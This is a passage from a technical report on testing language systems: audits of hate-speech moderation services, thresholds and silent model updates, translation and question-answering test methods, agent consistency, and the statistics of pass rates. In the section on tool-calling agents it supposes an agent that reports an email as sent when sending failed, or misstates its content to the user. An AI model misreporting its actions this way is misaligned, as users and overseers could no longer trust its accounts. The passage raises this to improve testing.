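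Signed averages can hide differences in opposite directions, as in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study. The real posts also provide little evidence about harmless speech, since 85% of the pairs (97% for Muslims) came from posts labeled hateful. The templates didn't mention disabled people, and only 31 pairs from real posts did.

Google's results were difficult to reconcile. Its AUC for ToxiGen texts about Muslims was 50%, no better than guessing, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores. A possible explanation is that Google's "Religion & belief" and "Health" categories describe a text's subject and don't indicate hate. If the auditors included those scores, harmless sentences about Muslims, Christians, Jewish people or disabled people would all score high, and some of Google's false alarms would come from the audit's setup.

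### Which words caused the errors

The auditors used SHAP to measure how much the services relied on identity terms. SHAP estimates each word's contribution to a score by hiding different combinations of words, sending the altered texts to the service and averaging how much the score rises when that word is visible.

Suppose a service gives "gay wedding" a score of 0.6. It gives 0.5 when only "gay" is visible, and 0.1 when "gay" is hidden, whether or not "wedding" is visible. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.4 when "wedding" is hidden and by 0.5 when it is visible, so the contribution of "gay" is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.05 for "wedding". The two contributions add up to 0.5, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

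A text of ten words has 1,024 such combinations, so the method requires many queries. The auditors therefore applied it only to errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen, but still needed more than a million queries. Querying Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests.

Identity terms were prominent in the false alarms, making up 26 of the 50 words or groups of similar words that contributed most to Google's. Among the misses, words such as "lucky" and "health" often lowered the score. But the analysis left out texts that the services classified correctly, so it can't show whether identity terms mattered more in errors than in correct decisions. The swaps are better evidence that these terms affect the scores.

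Two of the auditors also read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses, a 5% sample of the errors, and assigned each a likely cause. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.6 even after they excluded cases that either reader was unsure about. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27% of the false alarms, and counter-speech 6% to 9%.

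These percentages are shares of errors, not error rates. If the collection contained little counter-speech, a service could flag all of it and counter-speech would still be a small share of its false alarms. HateCheck measures the error rate directly, and Perspective flagged more than 80% of the counter-speech in it.

The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful.

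### How the threshold changes the verdict

On ToxiGen, Google's service was slightly more accurate than Perspective (62.7% compared with 61.6%), but Perspective had a higher AUC (82.9% compared with 65.0%). Perspective was much better at scoring hateful texts above harmless ones, but most hateful texts still scored below the threshold. The audit gives a threshold of 0.5 for the SHAP analysis and probably used it throughout, since the error rates match.

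An invented example shows what another threshold could do. Suppose a service scores 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless comments, with these results:

| Threshold | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 750 | 10 | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 80 | 73.5% |
| 0.3 | 150 | 300 | 77.5% |

An auditor who used a threshold of 0.7 would report that the service leaves people unprotected, while one who used 0.3 would report that it silences harmless speech. Accuracy is higher at 0.3, but only because half the test comments are hateful. On a forum where 100 of 10,000 comments are hateful, a threshold of 0.3 would catch 85 of them and wrongly flag 2,970 others, while 0.7 would catch 25 and wrongly flag 99. Accuracy would then be higher at 0.7, at about 98% compared with 70% at 0.3.

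The threshold can also create or hide a difference between groups. With the average scores above, a threshold of 0.4 would flag "Being Muslim is fun" but not "Being Christian is fun", while 0.5 would flag neither and 0.3 would flag both.

An auditor can avoid depending on one threshold by reporting results for many. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, so changing the threshold couldn't have brought Perspective into close agreement with the human judgments. But a customer has to pick one threshold, and *Lost in Moderation* found that only Perspective gave detailed advice on choosing it.

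### When the model changes without notice

An audit describes a service as it was when the auditor queried it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts to measure how much Perspective had changed. The collection contains about 100,000 sentence openings, which researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the openings toxic by September 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

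Researchers also use Perspective to grade other models, so a change in its scores can alter their results. Pozzobon and colleagues used it to rescore the stored outputs of HELM, a public benchmark of language models, about six months after the benchmark launched. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd least toxic.

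Some changes may be improvements, since slurs and coded language evolve and developers need to correct known biases. Jigsaw, for example, ran a public competition on the identity-term bias that Dixon and colleagues had found. If a text scores lower than it did before, results from different dates may not be comparable, though the drop doesn't show whether the new score is more accurate. Jigsaw told users that it couldn't announce every update.

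Auditors can check for changes to a service themselves by resending a fixed set of texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers do this whenever they add a model, and rescore the older models if the results have changed. *Lost in Moderation* repeated its labeled-data and swap experiments in June and July 2024, about three months after the audit began, and got consistent results.

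OpenAI's moderation service has the same problem as Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI now offers its moderation model under the name "omni-moderation-latest" and can change the model behind that name.

### Which audited services still run

Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the auditors began testing it, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. The old error rates don't apply to its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, because the two services classify content differently. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* says that the older service made a yes-or-no decision for each type of content, while the new one rates sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content at several levels of severity.

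Amazon Comprehend is still running. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* closes three functions to new customers, including one that checks whether prompts are safe, but leaves the others available. AWS still lists toxicity detection among Comprehend's features, and its *comprehend* reference page still includes sentiment analysis.

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw won't help customers move to another service.

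Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave to annotators. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that later researchers can compare new detectors with Perspective or try other thresholds. Researchers can't use the archive to run new swap tests, because those need scores for sentences that Perspective hasn't scored before.

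## Testing translation, question answering and other free-text output

Sentiment and moderation services return labels and scores, so a tester can see whether an answer has changed by comparing two values. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of checking that a synonym leaves a sentiment label unchanged. For free text, the tester first has to define "unchanged", because two correct translations of the same sentence may have hardly a word in common.

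In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) give more reasons why CheckList-style test cases don't suit translation. A system may translate a phrase correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another, and its next version may make errors in different sentences. A particular error may appear only once in a million sentences. A fixed set of sentences with labeled answers would therefore miss most errors and soon go out of date.

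### Five ways to compare outputs

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a notice on Zurich Zoo's website that offers children free entry on their birthday. Google Translate left out "on their birthday", and the zoo refused free entry to a 14-year-old whose father had relied on the translation.

A shorter version of the notice can show how each comparison rule goes wrong. Suppose a tester adds a typo to the German text and compares the translations before and after. The first translation is "Children get in free on their birthday." The table gives the second one, except where both are wrong:

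| Rule | False alarm | Missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "On their birthday, children get in free." | Both translations are "Children get in free." |
| Must contain "free" and "birthday" | "Children pay nothing on their birthday." | "Children get in free except on their birthday." |
| Same sentence structure | "Free entry for children on their birthday." | "Children get in free on their holiday." |
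| Similar meaning, as scored by a model | "Kids turning a year older today don't need a ticket." | "Children get in free except on their birthday." |
| Language model as judge | "Kids get in free on their birthday," if the judge objects to "kids" | "Children get in free," if the judge accepts it as a summary |

The outcomes in the first three rows follow from the rules. Those in the last two are only possible outcomes, because they depend on the model that does the scoring or judging.

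Looser rules accept more of the correct variations, but they rely on software that makes mistakes. Raunak and colleagues give a real example with COMET, a model that scores translation quality. The English sentence was an instruction to remind children to stay at least six feet apart. Two German translations were identical except that one used six meters and the other used six feet. COMET gave the wrong translation a higher score (8.73) than the correct one (6.00).

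Any rule that only compares two outputs can also miss an error that occurs in both. *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) therefore requires the quality scores for the translations of the original and edited sentences to be both high and similar. DeepL's translator failed one such test because it mistranslated "Metaverse". This rule can catch a repeated error only if the error lowers the quality scores.

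Using a language model as a judge requires the same caution. In the system-card tests, human reviewers rejected most of the failures that automated classifiers had flagged. A tester who uses a judge should check a sample of the outputs it passed as well as those it failed.

### Comparing sentence structure

Pinjia He and colleagues assume that similar sentences should have translations with similar structures. Their program replaces one noun or adjective at a time with a word that BERT suggests, then translates the original and the edited versions. For example, Google correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When "tall" replaced "smart", the translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

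A parser then labels the grammatical relations between the words of each translation, such as subject or modifier. The program counts each type of relation *r* and adds up the differences:

`distance = Σ |count of r in translation 1 − count of r in translation 2|`

The program reports an issue if the distance between the translations exceeds a threshold. The report contains the original sentence and the edited version whose translation differs most from the original's translation. Moving "on Friday" from the start of a sentence to the end changes many characters but should not change the counts used to calculate the distance.

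The researchers tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator on 200 sentences from CNN articles, translated from English into Chinese. They then read the reported issues and recorded how many contained a translation error. They also tried two other distances, one based on characters and one on types of phrase:

| What the program compared | Google: issues with an error | Bing: issues with an error |
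|---|---|---|
| Characters | 55 (55.0%) | 60 (58.8%) |
| Types of phrase | 62 (61.3%) | 67 (67.0%) |
| Relations between words | 64 (69.5%) | 70 (70.0%) |

Even with the best distance measure, about three in ten reports were false alarms. Some came from odd edits, such as changing "on the way" to "on the fact", and others from parser errors. False alarms also arose because correct translations can differ in structure, as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" do.

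The percentages probably overstate how well the structural rule identifies errors. An issue counts as correct if either translation contains any error, even one unrelated to the difference in structure. Google's translations of the original sentences in these issues contained 55 distinct errors, so pairs chosen at random might also have contained many errors. The distance is still somewhat informative, since raising the threshold from 4 to 15 increased accuracy on Bing from 70% to 86%, although the program then reported fewer issues.

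Comparing structure also misses wrong words that leave the structure unchanged. According to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024), a later method called SemMT instead uses text-search patterns called regular expressions to compare logical relations and quantifiers (words like "all" and "some").

### Detectors for particular errors

Raunak and colleagues wrote seven detectors that each look for one kind of error instead of judging the whole sentence. The detectors cover physical units, currencies, large numbers, other numerical values, web addresses, missing content and invented content. Each detector needs only a source sentence and its translation, so a tester can run it on millions of sentences without reference translations.

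The detector for units uses a table of allowed translations. If the English text contains "feet", the German must contain *Fuß* or another listed form. The researchers ran each version on a million translated sentences and read 100 of the cases it flagged:

| Version | Change | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 72% |
| 2 | Check only units that follow a number | 94% |
| 3 | Correct and extend the table | 100% |

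The first change removed idioms such as "every inch" of a street, which a German translation can reasonably render with centimeters. The second dealt with valid translations missing from the table, such as *Morgen* for "acres". Even with no false alarms in 100 cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

In January 2021, the researchers ran all seven detectors on 100,000 English sentences that commercial services had translated into German. The detectors found 318 errors in Google's translations, 54 in Amazon's and 25 in Microsoft's. One Google translation changed a social distance of 6 feet to 6 meters, and another changed a price of £14 to €15.

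These figures are minimums, because the detectors skip doubtful cases to avoid false alarms. The ranking of the services is fair only if the detectors miss a similar share of each one's errors. The researchers worked at Microsoft, whose service had the fewest errors, so independent replication would be useful.

The detectors also depend on a policy about what a translation should do. They treat translating "10 miles" as "16 km" as an error, even though the conversion is right. Raunak and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't trust translation models to do arithmetic consistently. This policy is sensible for a medical leaflet, but a travel site might prefer the conversion.

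Because such errors are rare, the researchers also generated sentences more likely to reveal them by replacing one unit with another. In one sentence, a plesiosaur's teeth became 43 feet long instead of 43 mm. Their own translation system made 4,503 errors on 204,029 of these sentences, or 2.2%. On a million ordinary sentences, most of which contain no unit, their three systems made 126 to 151 unit errors each. The new sentences can be absurd, but the correct translation of "43 feet" is still clear.

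### Candidate translations from a language model

Writing the tables by hand takes time and has to be repeated for each language. Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, gave this work to ChatGPT. They asked it for sentences that each contain one item of a given kind, such as a unit or a currency, and collected 1,000 sentences per kind. They then asked for every valid translation of the item alone. With *C* as the resulting list, the rule is:

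`b = 1 if the translation contains any item in C, otherwise 0`

For "I ran 3 miles" in German, *C* might contain *Meilen* and *mi*, so a translation with *Meilen* passes and one with *km* fails. This is a minimum functionality test, which the researchers consider better suited to translation than invariance or directional tests because the result doesn't depend on how the rest of the sentence is worded.

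However, a search for short strings can accept wrong translations. The paper's rule ignores capitals and accepts a match inside a longer word, so *mi* would also match the common German word *mit* ("with"). The wrong translation *Ich lief mit Anna 3 km* would pass. The rule also doesn't check whether the item is in the right place.

The researchers tested six open models and one unnamed commercial system on translation from English into German, Spanish or Japanese, though not every model covered all three. The commercial system scored best or nearly best on ordinary quality measures but did poorly on whole numbers in Spanish. It kept the English comma in "12,577", which is normal in some Spanish-speaking countries and wrong in others. Another system, OPUS-MT, changed "scientificjournal" to "cientificojournal" in a web address, which few users in any country would want.

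To check the pass and fail decisions for Spanish, the researchers read 100 passes and 100 failures for each kind of item. Most kinds had few mistakes, but many correct translations of units, large numbers and currencies had failed because ChatGPT's lists were incomplete. After the researchers corrected the lists, a second sample contained almost no mistakes. The corrections raised every model's pass rate, so the original lists still gave a reasonable ranking of the models.

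Idioms have too many valid translations to list, so for "over the moon" the researchers used one correct Spanish translation, *muy emocionado* ("very excited"), and one literal translation, *sobre la luna*. A model scored how closely phrases in the output resembled each, and the output passed if it was at least as close to the correct translation as to the literal one.

This method was unreliable. Of 100 German translations that passed, 59 were wrong, and of 100 that failed, 16 were right. If half of all German translations had passed, only about 29% of the total would have been correct. In Spanish, 50 of the 100 that passed were wrong, and 11 of the 100 that failed were right. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that the source sentences often contained the idiom's meaning as well as the idiom, so a translation could resemble the correct phrase without translating the idiom correctly.

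### CheckList's reading-comprehension tests

Question answering is easier to score when the model must copy its answer from a short passage. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a large BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model had an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD, where F1 measures the overlap between the words of its answer and those of the reference answer. On CheckList's minimum functionality tests, it often got very short passages wrong:

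| Passage | Question | BERT's answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard bothers Elizabeth. | Who is bothered? | Richard | 60.8% |
| Jose hates Lisa. Kevin is hated by Lisa. | Who hates Kevin? | Jose | 95.7% |
| Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser. | Who is a journalist? | Melissa | 100% |
| Victoria and Alex are friends. Her mom is an agent. | Whose mom is an agent? | Alex | 100% |
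| Kimberly and Jennifer are friends. The former is a teacher. | Who is a teacher? | Jennifer | 100% |
| Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. | Who is not an actor? | Mark | 100% |
| Jonathan bought a truck. Isabella bought a hamster. | Who bought an animal? | Jonathan | 26.2% |

Three of these tests concern coreference ("he" and "she", "his" and "her", and "former" and "latter"), and the model failed every case. Random guessing between two names would fail only half the time, so a 100% failure rate means either that the model consistently chose the wrong name or that each case combined several questions and failed if any answer was wrong. Either way, the model showed no sign of using the pronoun.

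The comparison rule explains some of the other failures. In one passage, two people were journalists, but one of them, Abigail, is now a model. When asked who is a model, BERT copied out "Abigail were journalists, but there was a change in Abigail". This counts as a failure even though it includes the right name. A rule that required only the name would have passed it, although no user would call it a good answer.

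In CheckList's invariance tests, a typo in the question changed the model's answer in 11.6% of cases, and an irrelevant sentence added to the passage changed it in 9.8%. In one case, misspelling "duty" as "udty" changed an answer about a steam engine from 7 million to 5 million.

Ji and colleagues later found 1,732 wrong answers to questions derived from SQuAD 2.0 and estimated that 97.3% of the errors they reported were real. These figures, like CheckList's, are for older models that copy answers from a passage, not for recent chatbots.

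### Turning an answer into a new question

*Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively* (Chen, Jin and Xie, 2021) presents QAAskeR, a method for testing a question answering system without knowing any correct answers. It uses the system's first answer to ask more questions about the same fact. If the system answers "Who wrote *Emma*?" with "Jane Austen", for example, it should answer yes to "Did Jane Austen write *Emma*?"

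Chen and colleagues use three metamorphic relations of this kind and report violations in over 80% of valid cases for a leading algorithm of the time. A poorly chosen follow-up question can cause a false alarm. "What did Jane Austen write?" has several correct answers, so "*Persuasion*" would not contradict the first answer. The method can also miss errors, since a system passes if it says that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Emma* and then answers yes when asked whether she did.

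*Knowledge Graph Driven Inference Testing for Question Answering Software* (2024) extends the idea to questions whose answers follow from other answers. For example, if a system answers that Oslo is the capital of Norway, it should also answer that Oslo is in Norway.

QAAskeR starts from existing questions, so it never tests parts of a passage that those questions don't cover. *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation* (2025) instead uses large language models to write questions from the whole passage. These questions need checking too, since an ambiguous question can make a correct system appear inconsistent.

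### Agents that call tools

An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that search email or create calendar events. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models released in 2024 and 2025 the same 19 tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so the runs measure how much an agent's behavior varies when the task and tools do not change.

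Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time on average. Yagubyan says this was true even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. To compare tool calls, he counted how many tools one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

`similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer sequence`

If one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another searches the contacts before doing the same two things, the runs differ by one step out of three, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69.

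Yagubyan concludes that tests should check tool calls rather than the wording of replies. He grouped the runs by model and task. In the groups with more consistent tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the others. The consistency of the tool calls' arguments was not significantly related to correctness.

The evidence supports checking the agent's tool calls, but it doesn't justify ignoring the text of the reply. Exact match is the strictest way to compare text, so the low agreement doesn't show that looser checks would fail. The link between tool sequences and correctness also exists partly by definition, because a run counted as correct only if the agent called the required tools. An agent that sometimes skipped a required tool would therefore lower both figures.

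One task asked the agent to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved to 3pm. The test required a contact lookup and an email to an address beginning "alice@" with "3pm" in the body. It would wrongly fail a message that said "15:00" and wrongly pass one that said "The meeting has moved from 3pm to 5pm". Checking only the names of the tools called would be even less informative, since an agent could make the same calls every time and always write to the wrong person.

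Checking only the calls also misses errors in what the agent tells the user. An agent could send Alice the correct message but wrongly tell the user that the message said 4pm. With real tools, the email might fail to send and the agent might still report success, but the sequence of calls would look the same as if the email had been sent. Catching either error requires checking the agent's reply against the results the tools returned.

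## What a pass rate measures

A functionality's pass rate is the share of its test cases that pass. The tester's rule marks each case as a pass or a failure, whether the system returns a label, a translation or a series of tool calls. HateCheck tests negated hate with 133 cases, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Perspective got five of them right, a pass rate of 3.8%.

Perspective's 96% error rate on negated hate estimates how often it would wrongly flag other sentences built from similar templates and word lists. Its error rate on real posts could differ, because nobody drew the templates at random from such posts, where people write at greater length and leave other clues to what they mean. CheckList's BERT sentiment model, for instance, was right about most natural film-review sentences with a negation but wrong about most cases in one negation test.

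### Cases from one template change together

A pass rate based on 500 cases is less precise than it looks when the cases come from the same template, because they aren't 500 separate pieces of evidence. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT and several other models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, ten times each with different random seeds. Accuracy hardly varied on MNLI, a standard benchmark, but the best and worst runs were 4 points apart on HANS, a test set built from templates, and 10 points apart on a test of numerical reasoning.

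To find the cause, they split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. *C*ᵢ is 1 if the model gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of examples:

`Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) · Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), for i < j`

The first part comes from individual examples changing on their own, and the second from examples changing together. The table gives the square root of each for BERT, in percentage points, so the columns don't add up. EQUATE is a collection of problems about quantities.

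| Test set | Total variation | Examples changing alone | Examples changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, synthetic text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples and found that the strongly correlated ones formed blocks, each from a single template. This makes sense because sentences from one template share their grammar and most of their words. Röttger and colleagues cite this work as their reason for varying the vocabulary and syntax within each HateCheck functionality.

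### Counting templates as well as sentences

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They usually correct for it with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model evaluation. Let *n* be the number of cases, *m* the number per template, and ρ the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. ρ is 0 when knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 when the two always match.

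`effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)`

HateCheck had 3,495 cases from 460 templates, or about 7.6 per template, before unclear cases were removed. If ρ is 0.8, the divisor is 6.28, and the cases give as much information as about 557 independent ones.

Adding more words to the slots would hardly help. With ρ at 0.8, the effective size can't exceed 460 / 0.8, or 575, however many sentences each template produces. Doubling the number of templates would double the effective size. A tester who fills three templates to get 500 cases has the equivalent of about four independent cases.

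The value of 0.8 is an assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives real figures for three benchmarks whose questions come in groups. He calculated the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, first as if all questions were independent and then allowing for the groups. Squaring the ratio of the two gives the design effect, from which ρ follows:

| Benchmark | What a group shares | Questions per group | Ratio of standard errors | Implied ρ |
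|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | A math problem, in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The values for DROP and RACE-H are rough because the formula assumes groups of equal size. All three values are well below 0.8, but sentences that differ in one word are probably more alike than questions about the same passage.

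HateCheck's published results also put an upper bound on ρ for one model. On identical templates, the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets got 34.9% of the sentences about women right, compared with about 70% for each other group. It must therefore have got some cases right and others wrong within many templates, and its ρ can't have been above about 0.74. Perspective's accuracy was nearly the same for every group, so its ρ could be close to 1. If ρ were 0.28, as it is for MGSM, HateCheck's effective size would be about 1,230.

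The correction can change whether a difference between two models looks real. HateCheck's two BERT models got 63.2% and 60.2% of the 3,728 final cases right. If the cases were independent, the 95% margin of error on that 3-point difference would be about 2.2 points. With a design effect of 6.28, the margin is about 5.5 points, which is larger than the difference. Miller recommends comparing two models case by case, which usually shrinks the margin because models tend to get the same questions wrong. This requires each model's result on every case, not just the totals.

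Running a chatbot several times on each case doesn't create new cases. Miller first averages the runs for each question, then calculates the standard error from those averages.

Comparing models on many functionalities also makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. If two detectors were equally good, comparing them on 29 functionalities at the usual 5% level would still produce one or two "significant" differences on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all the comparisons a tester could have reported, including those left out of the write-up.

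### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model's true failure rate on some kind of sentence is *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n`

| Independent cases, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
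| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Perspective recognized all 133 direct threats in HateCheck. If those cases were independent, a failure rate above 2.2% would be unlikely. But the cases come from only 19 templates, each filled in with seven groups. If the cases from a template always pass or fail together, there are only 19 independent results, and the failure rate could be almost 15%.

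The usual standard error formula gives zero when every case passes, so it is not useful here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items, and proposes a Bayesian method that models the groups directly. Miller's correction for groups has a similar limit. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such corrections need about 50 groups, but many HateCheck functionalities seem to have about 20 templates.

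These limits apply only to sentences like the ones in the test. Passing 3,000 cases of "I am going to shoot the next ..." is little evidence of how a model handles threats written as jokes.

### How the weights change the ranking

To get one score for a whole suite, the tester must decide how much each result counts. The table combines HateCheck's published accuracies in several ways and also includes a program that labels everything hateful. The capability row averages the functionality accuracies within each of HateCheck's 11 capabilities, then averages the 11 results.

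| How results count | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja | Always "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case equally | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% | 68.8% |
| Every functionality equally | 63.5% | 61.4% | 76.9% | 36.6% | 62.1% |
| Every capability equally | 63.3% | 62.1% | 76.3% | 40.0% | 57.6% |
| Both labels equally | 55.8% | 57.0% | 68.9% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
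| Only the worst functionality | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| As if 5% of posts were hateful | 38.0% | 49.4% | 50.3% | 82.7% | 5.0% |

The program that reads nothing has a higher pass rate than both BERT models when results are averaged by case, because most of the cases are hateful. Its pass rate is between theirs when averaged by functionality and below both when averaged by capability. The ranking of the two BERT models also reverses when the labels are weighted equally.

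An average over functionalities depends on how finely the test designers divided each skill. HateCheck has five functionalities for unusual spelling and two for counter-speech, so spelling counts two and a half times as much. If the designers had divided counter-speech into five functionalities, the scores would have changed without any change in the detectors. Averaging by capability avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which capabilities the designers chose.

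Judging a model by its worst functionality keeps strong results from hiding a serious weakness. Perspective leads on the first four measures but ranks behind both BERT models on this one. However, the lowest of 29 uncertain scores tends to be low partly by chance, and a single mislabeled test can determine it, as CheckList's test of asymmetric relations could have done.

The last row uses roughly the share of hateful tweets in the BERT models' training data. SiftNinja comes first in that row because it flags so little. Its score there doesn't predict its accuracy on a real site, since HateCheck's harmless cases are written to resemble hate and most harmless posts don't. A better weighting would use how often each functionality occurs in the site's own posts, which HateCheck can't provide.

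Errors also differ in the harm they do. Suppose a site considers one missed hateful post as bad as 20 harmless posts wrongly flagged. If 5% of posts are hateful, as before, SiftNinja's errors per 100 posts would be as bad as 104 wrongly flagged posts and Perspective's as bad as 60, so Perspective would again do better. The ratio of 20 is invented, and a newspaper's comment section and a support forum for refugees could reasonably choose very different ratios.

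### For and against a single score

Luz de Araujo and Roth compare models by their average pass rate over functionalities, and also report the individual pass rates. They needed a way to rank 24 combinations of training set-up and method on suites with dozens of functionalities. A developer who retrains a model every week has the same need. Someone who picks a model after reading 29 separate pass rates is also weighting them, but doesn't state the weights.

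Choosing a score in advance also prevents a developer from quoting only the tests on which the new version did better. The score tends to be steadier than the pass rate of one functionality with 20 templates. Luz de Araujo and Roth combine the average with held-out accuracy in a score called *G*, and note that held-out accuracy counts for more in it than any one functionality.

The case against reporting an average pass rate is that it is of little use to a developer. Perspective's 76.6% average includes 100% on direct threats and 3.8% on negated hate, and only the second figure shows a problem to fix. An average can also rise when a model gets better at handling typos, even if it gets worse at counter-speech. Zhou and colleagues advise against using test sets of this kind as benchmarks at all, because developers can easily overfit to them.

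A single score seems reasonable for choosing between versions of a model, provided the developer also sets minimum pass rates for the most important tests. The score should appear next to those of programs that always give the same answer. Without that comparison, a reader might take 63.2% for a mediocre result without realizing that a program that labels everything hateful scores 68.8%.

### Negative predictive power

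Röttger and colleagues write that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power", a term from a 2020 paper by Gardner and others. A failed test reveals a weakness, while a passed test shows only that this weakness didn't appear. (The medical term "negative predictive value" is different and means the chance that a person who tests negative is healthy.) Röttger and colleagues would consider it a misuse of HateCheck to make broad claims about a model because it passed, and they recommend using the suite alongside held-out examples of real hate speech.

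The claim "This detector understands negation" covers an unlimited number of sentences, so one clear counterexample disproves it, but no finite number of successes can prove it. A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability entirely, though. For example, RoBERTa failed a third of the questions in one set about "before" and "after" but none in another.

Passing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a weakness if a model with that weakness would probably have failed, so passes on 300 varied templates are stronger evidence than passes on 300 names in one template. SiftNinja's perfect score on harmless swearing is poor evidence that it can tell harmless swearing from hate, because it also failed to flag 98.6% of the hateful swearing.

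### Looking for a measure of coverage

Software engineers can partly tell what a test suite missed by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A test cannot find a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage shows engineers where to test next. Coverage is almost useless for a neural network, which does nearly the same arithmetic for every sentence, so one test sentence could run almost all the code.

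The simplest substitute is a list of capabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues call theirs a starting point, not a complete list. It has some of the best evidence behind it, since testers who had the list found more than twice as many serious bugs as those without it. This shows that a list helps people find failures, but not that few failures remain once every capability on it has a test. More ideas for tests don't always lead to more failures either, since Weaver's users identified many more concepts to test but found no more failing tests.

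With a list of requirements, test coverage can be calculated as a percentage. HateCheck covers 29 of the 59 candidate functionalities from its interviews and literature review, or 49%. LEST had suitable requests for 17 of the 29 testable claims it found in two system cards, or 59%. Knowing which items are untested is useful, but the percentage depends on who wrote the list, and leaving untested items off the list raises it. Röttger and colleagues didn't test whether detectors fail more often on the 30 candidates they left out of HateCheck.

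Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, measured coverage inside the model instead. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, and calculates further numbers, called attention weights, for each pair of words. The researchers divided the range of each number into bins and counted the bins that a suite's sentences reached:

`coverage = bins reached / all bins`

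The MNCOVER measure counts only activity from the words and word pairs that a separate training step identifies as important to the model's predictions. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals, so testers can't use it on most commercial services.

In their main experiment, Sekhon and colleagues took CheckList-style tests of up to 1,500 cases each and dropped every case that added too little coverage. This removed more than 60% of the cases on average. They report that it raised the failure rate by 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa, which would mean the remaining cases were much better at exposing faults.

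But those gains come from the best of ten coverage thresholds for each test, chosen after the failure rates were known. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa. Dropping cases at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so coverage was little or no better than chance at picking out failures. The filter also selects only from existing cases, so it can't reveal a failure that the full suite missed.

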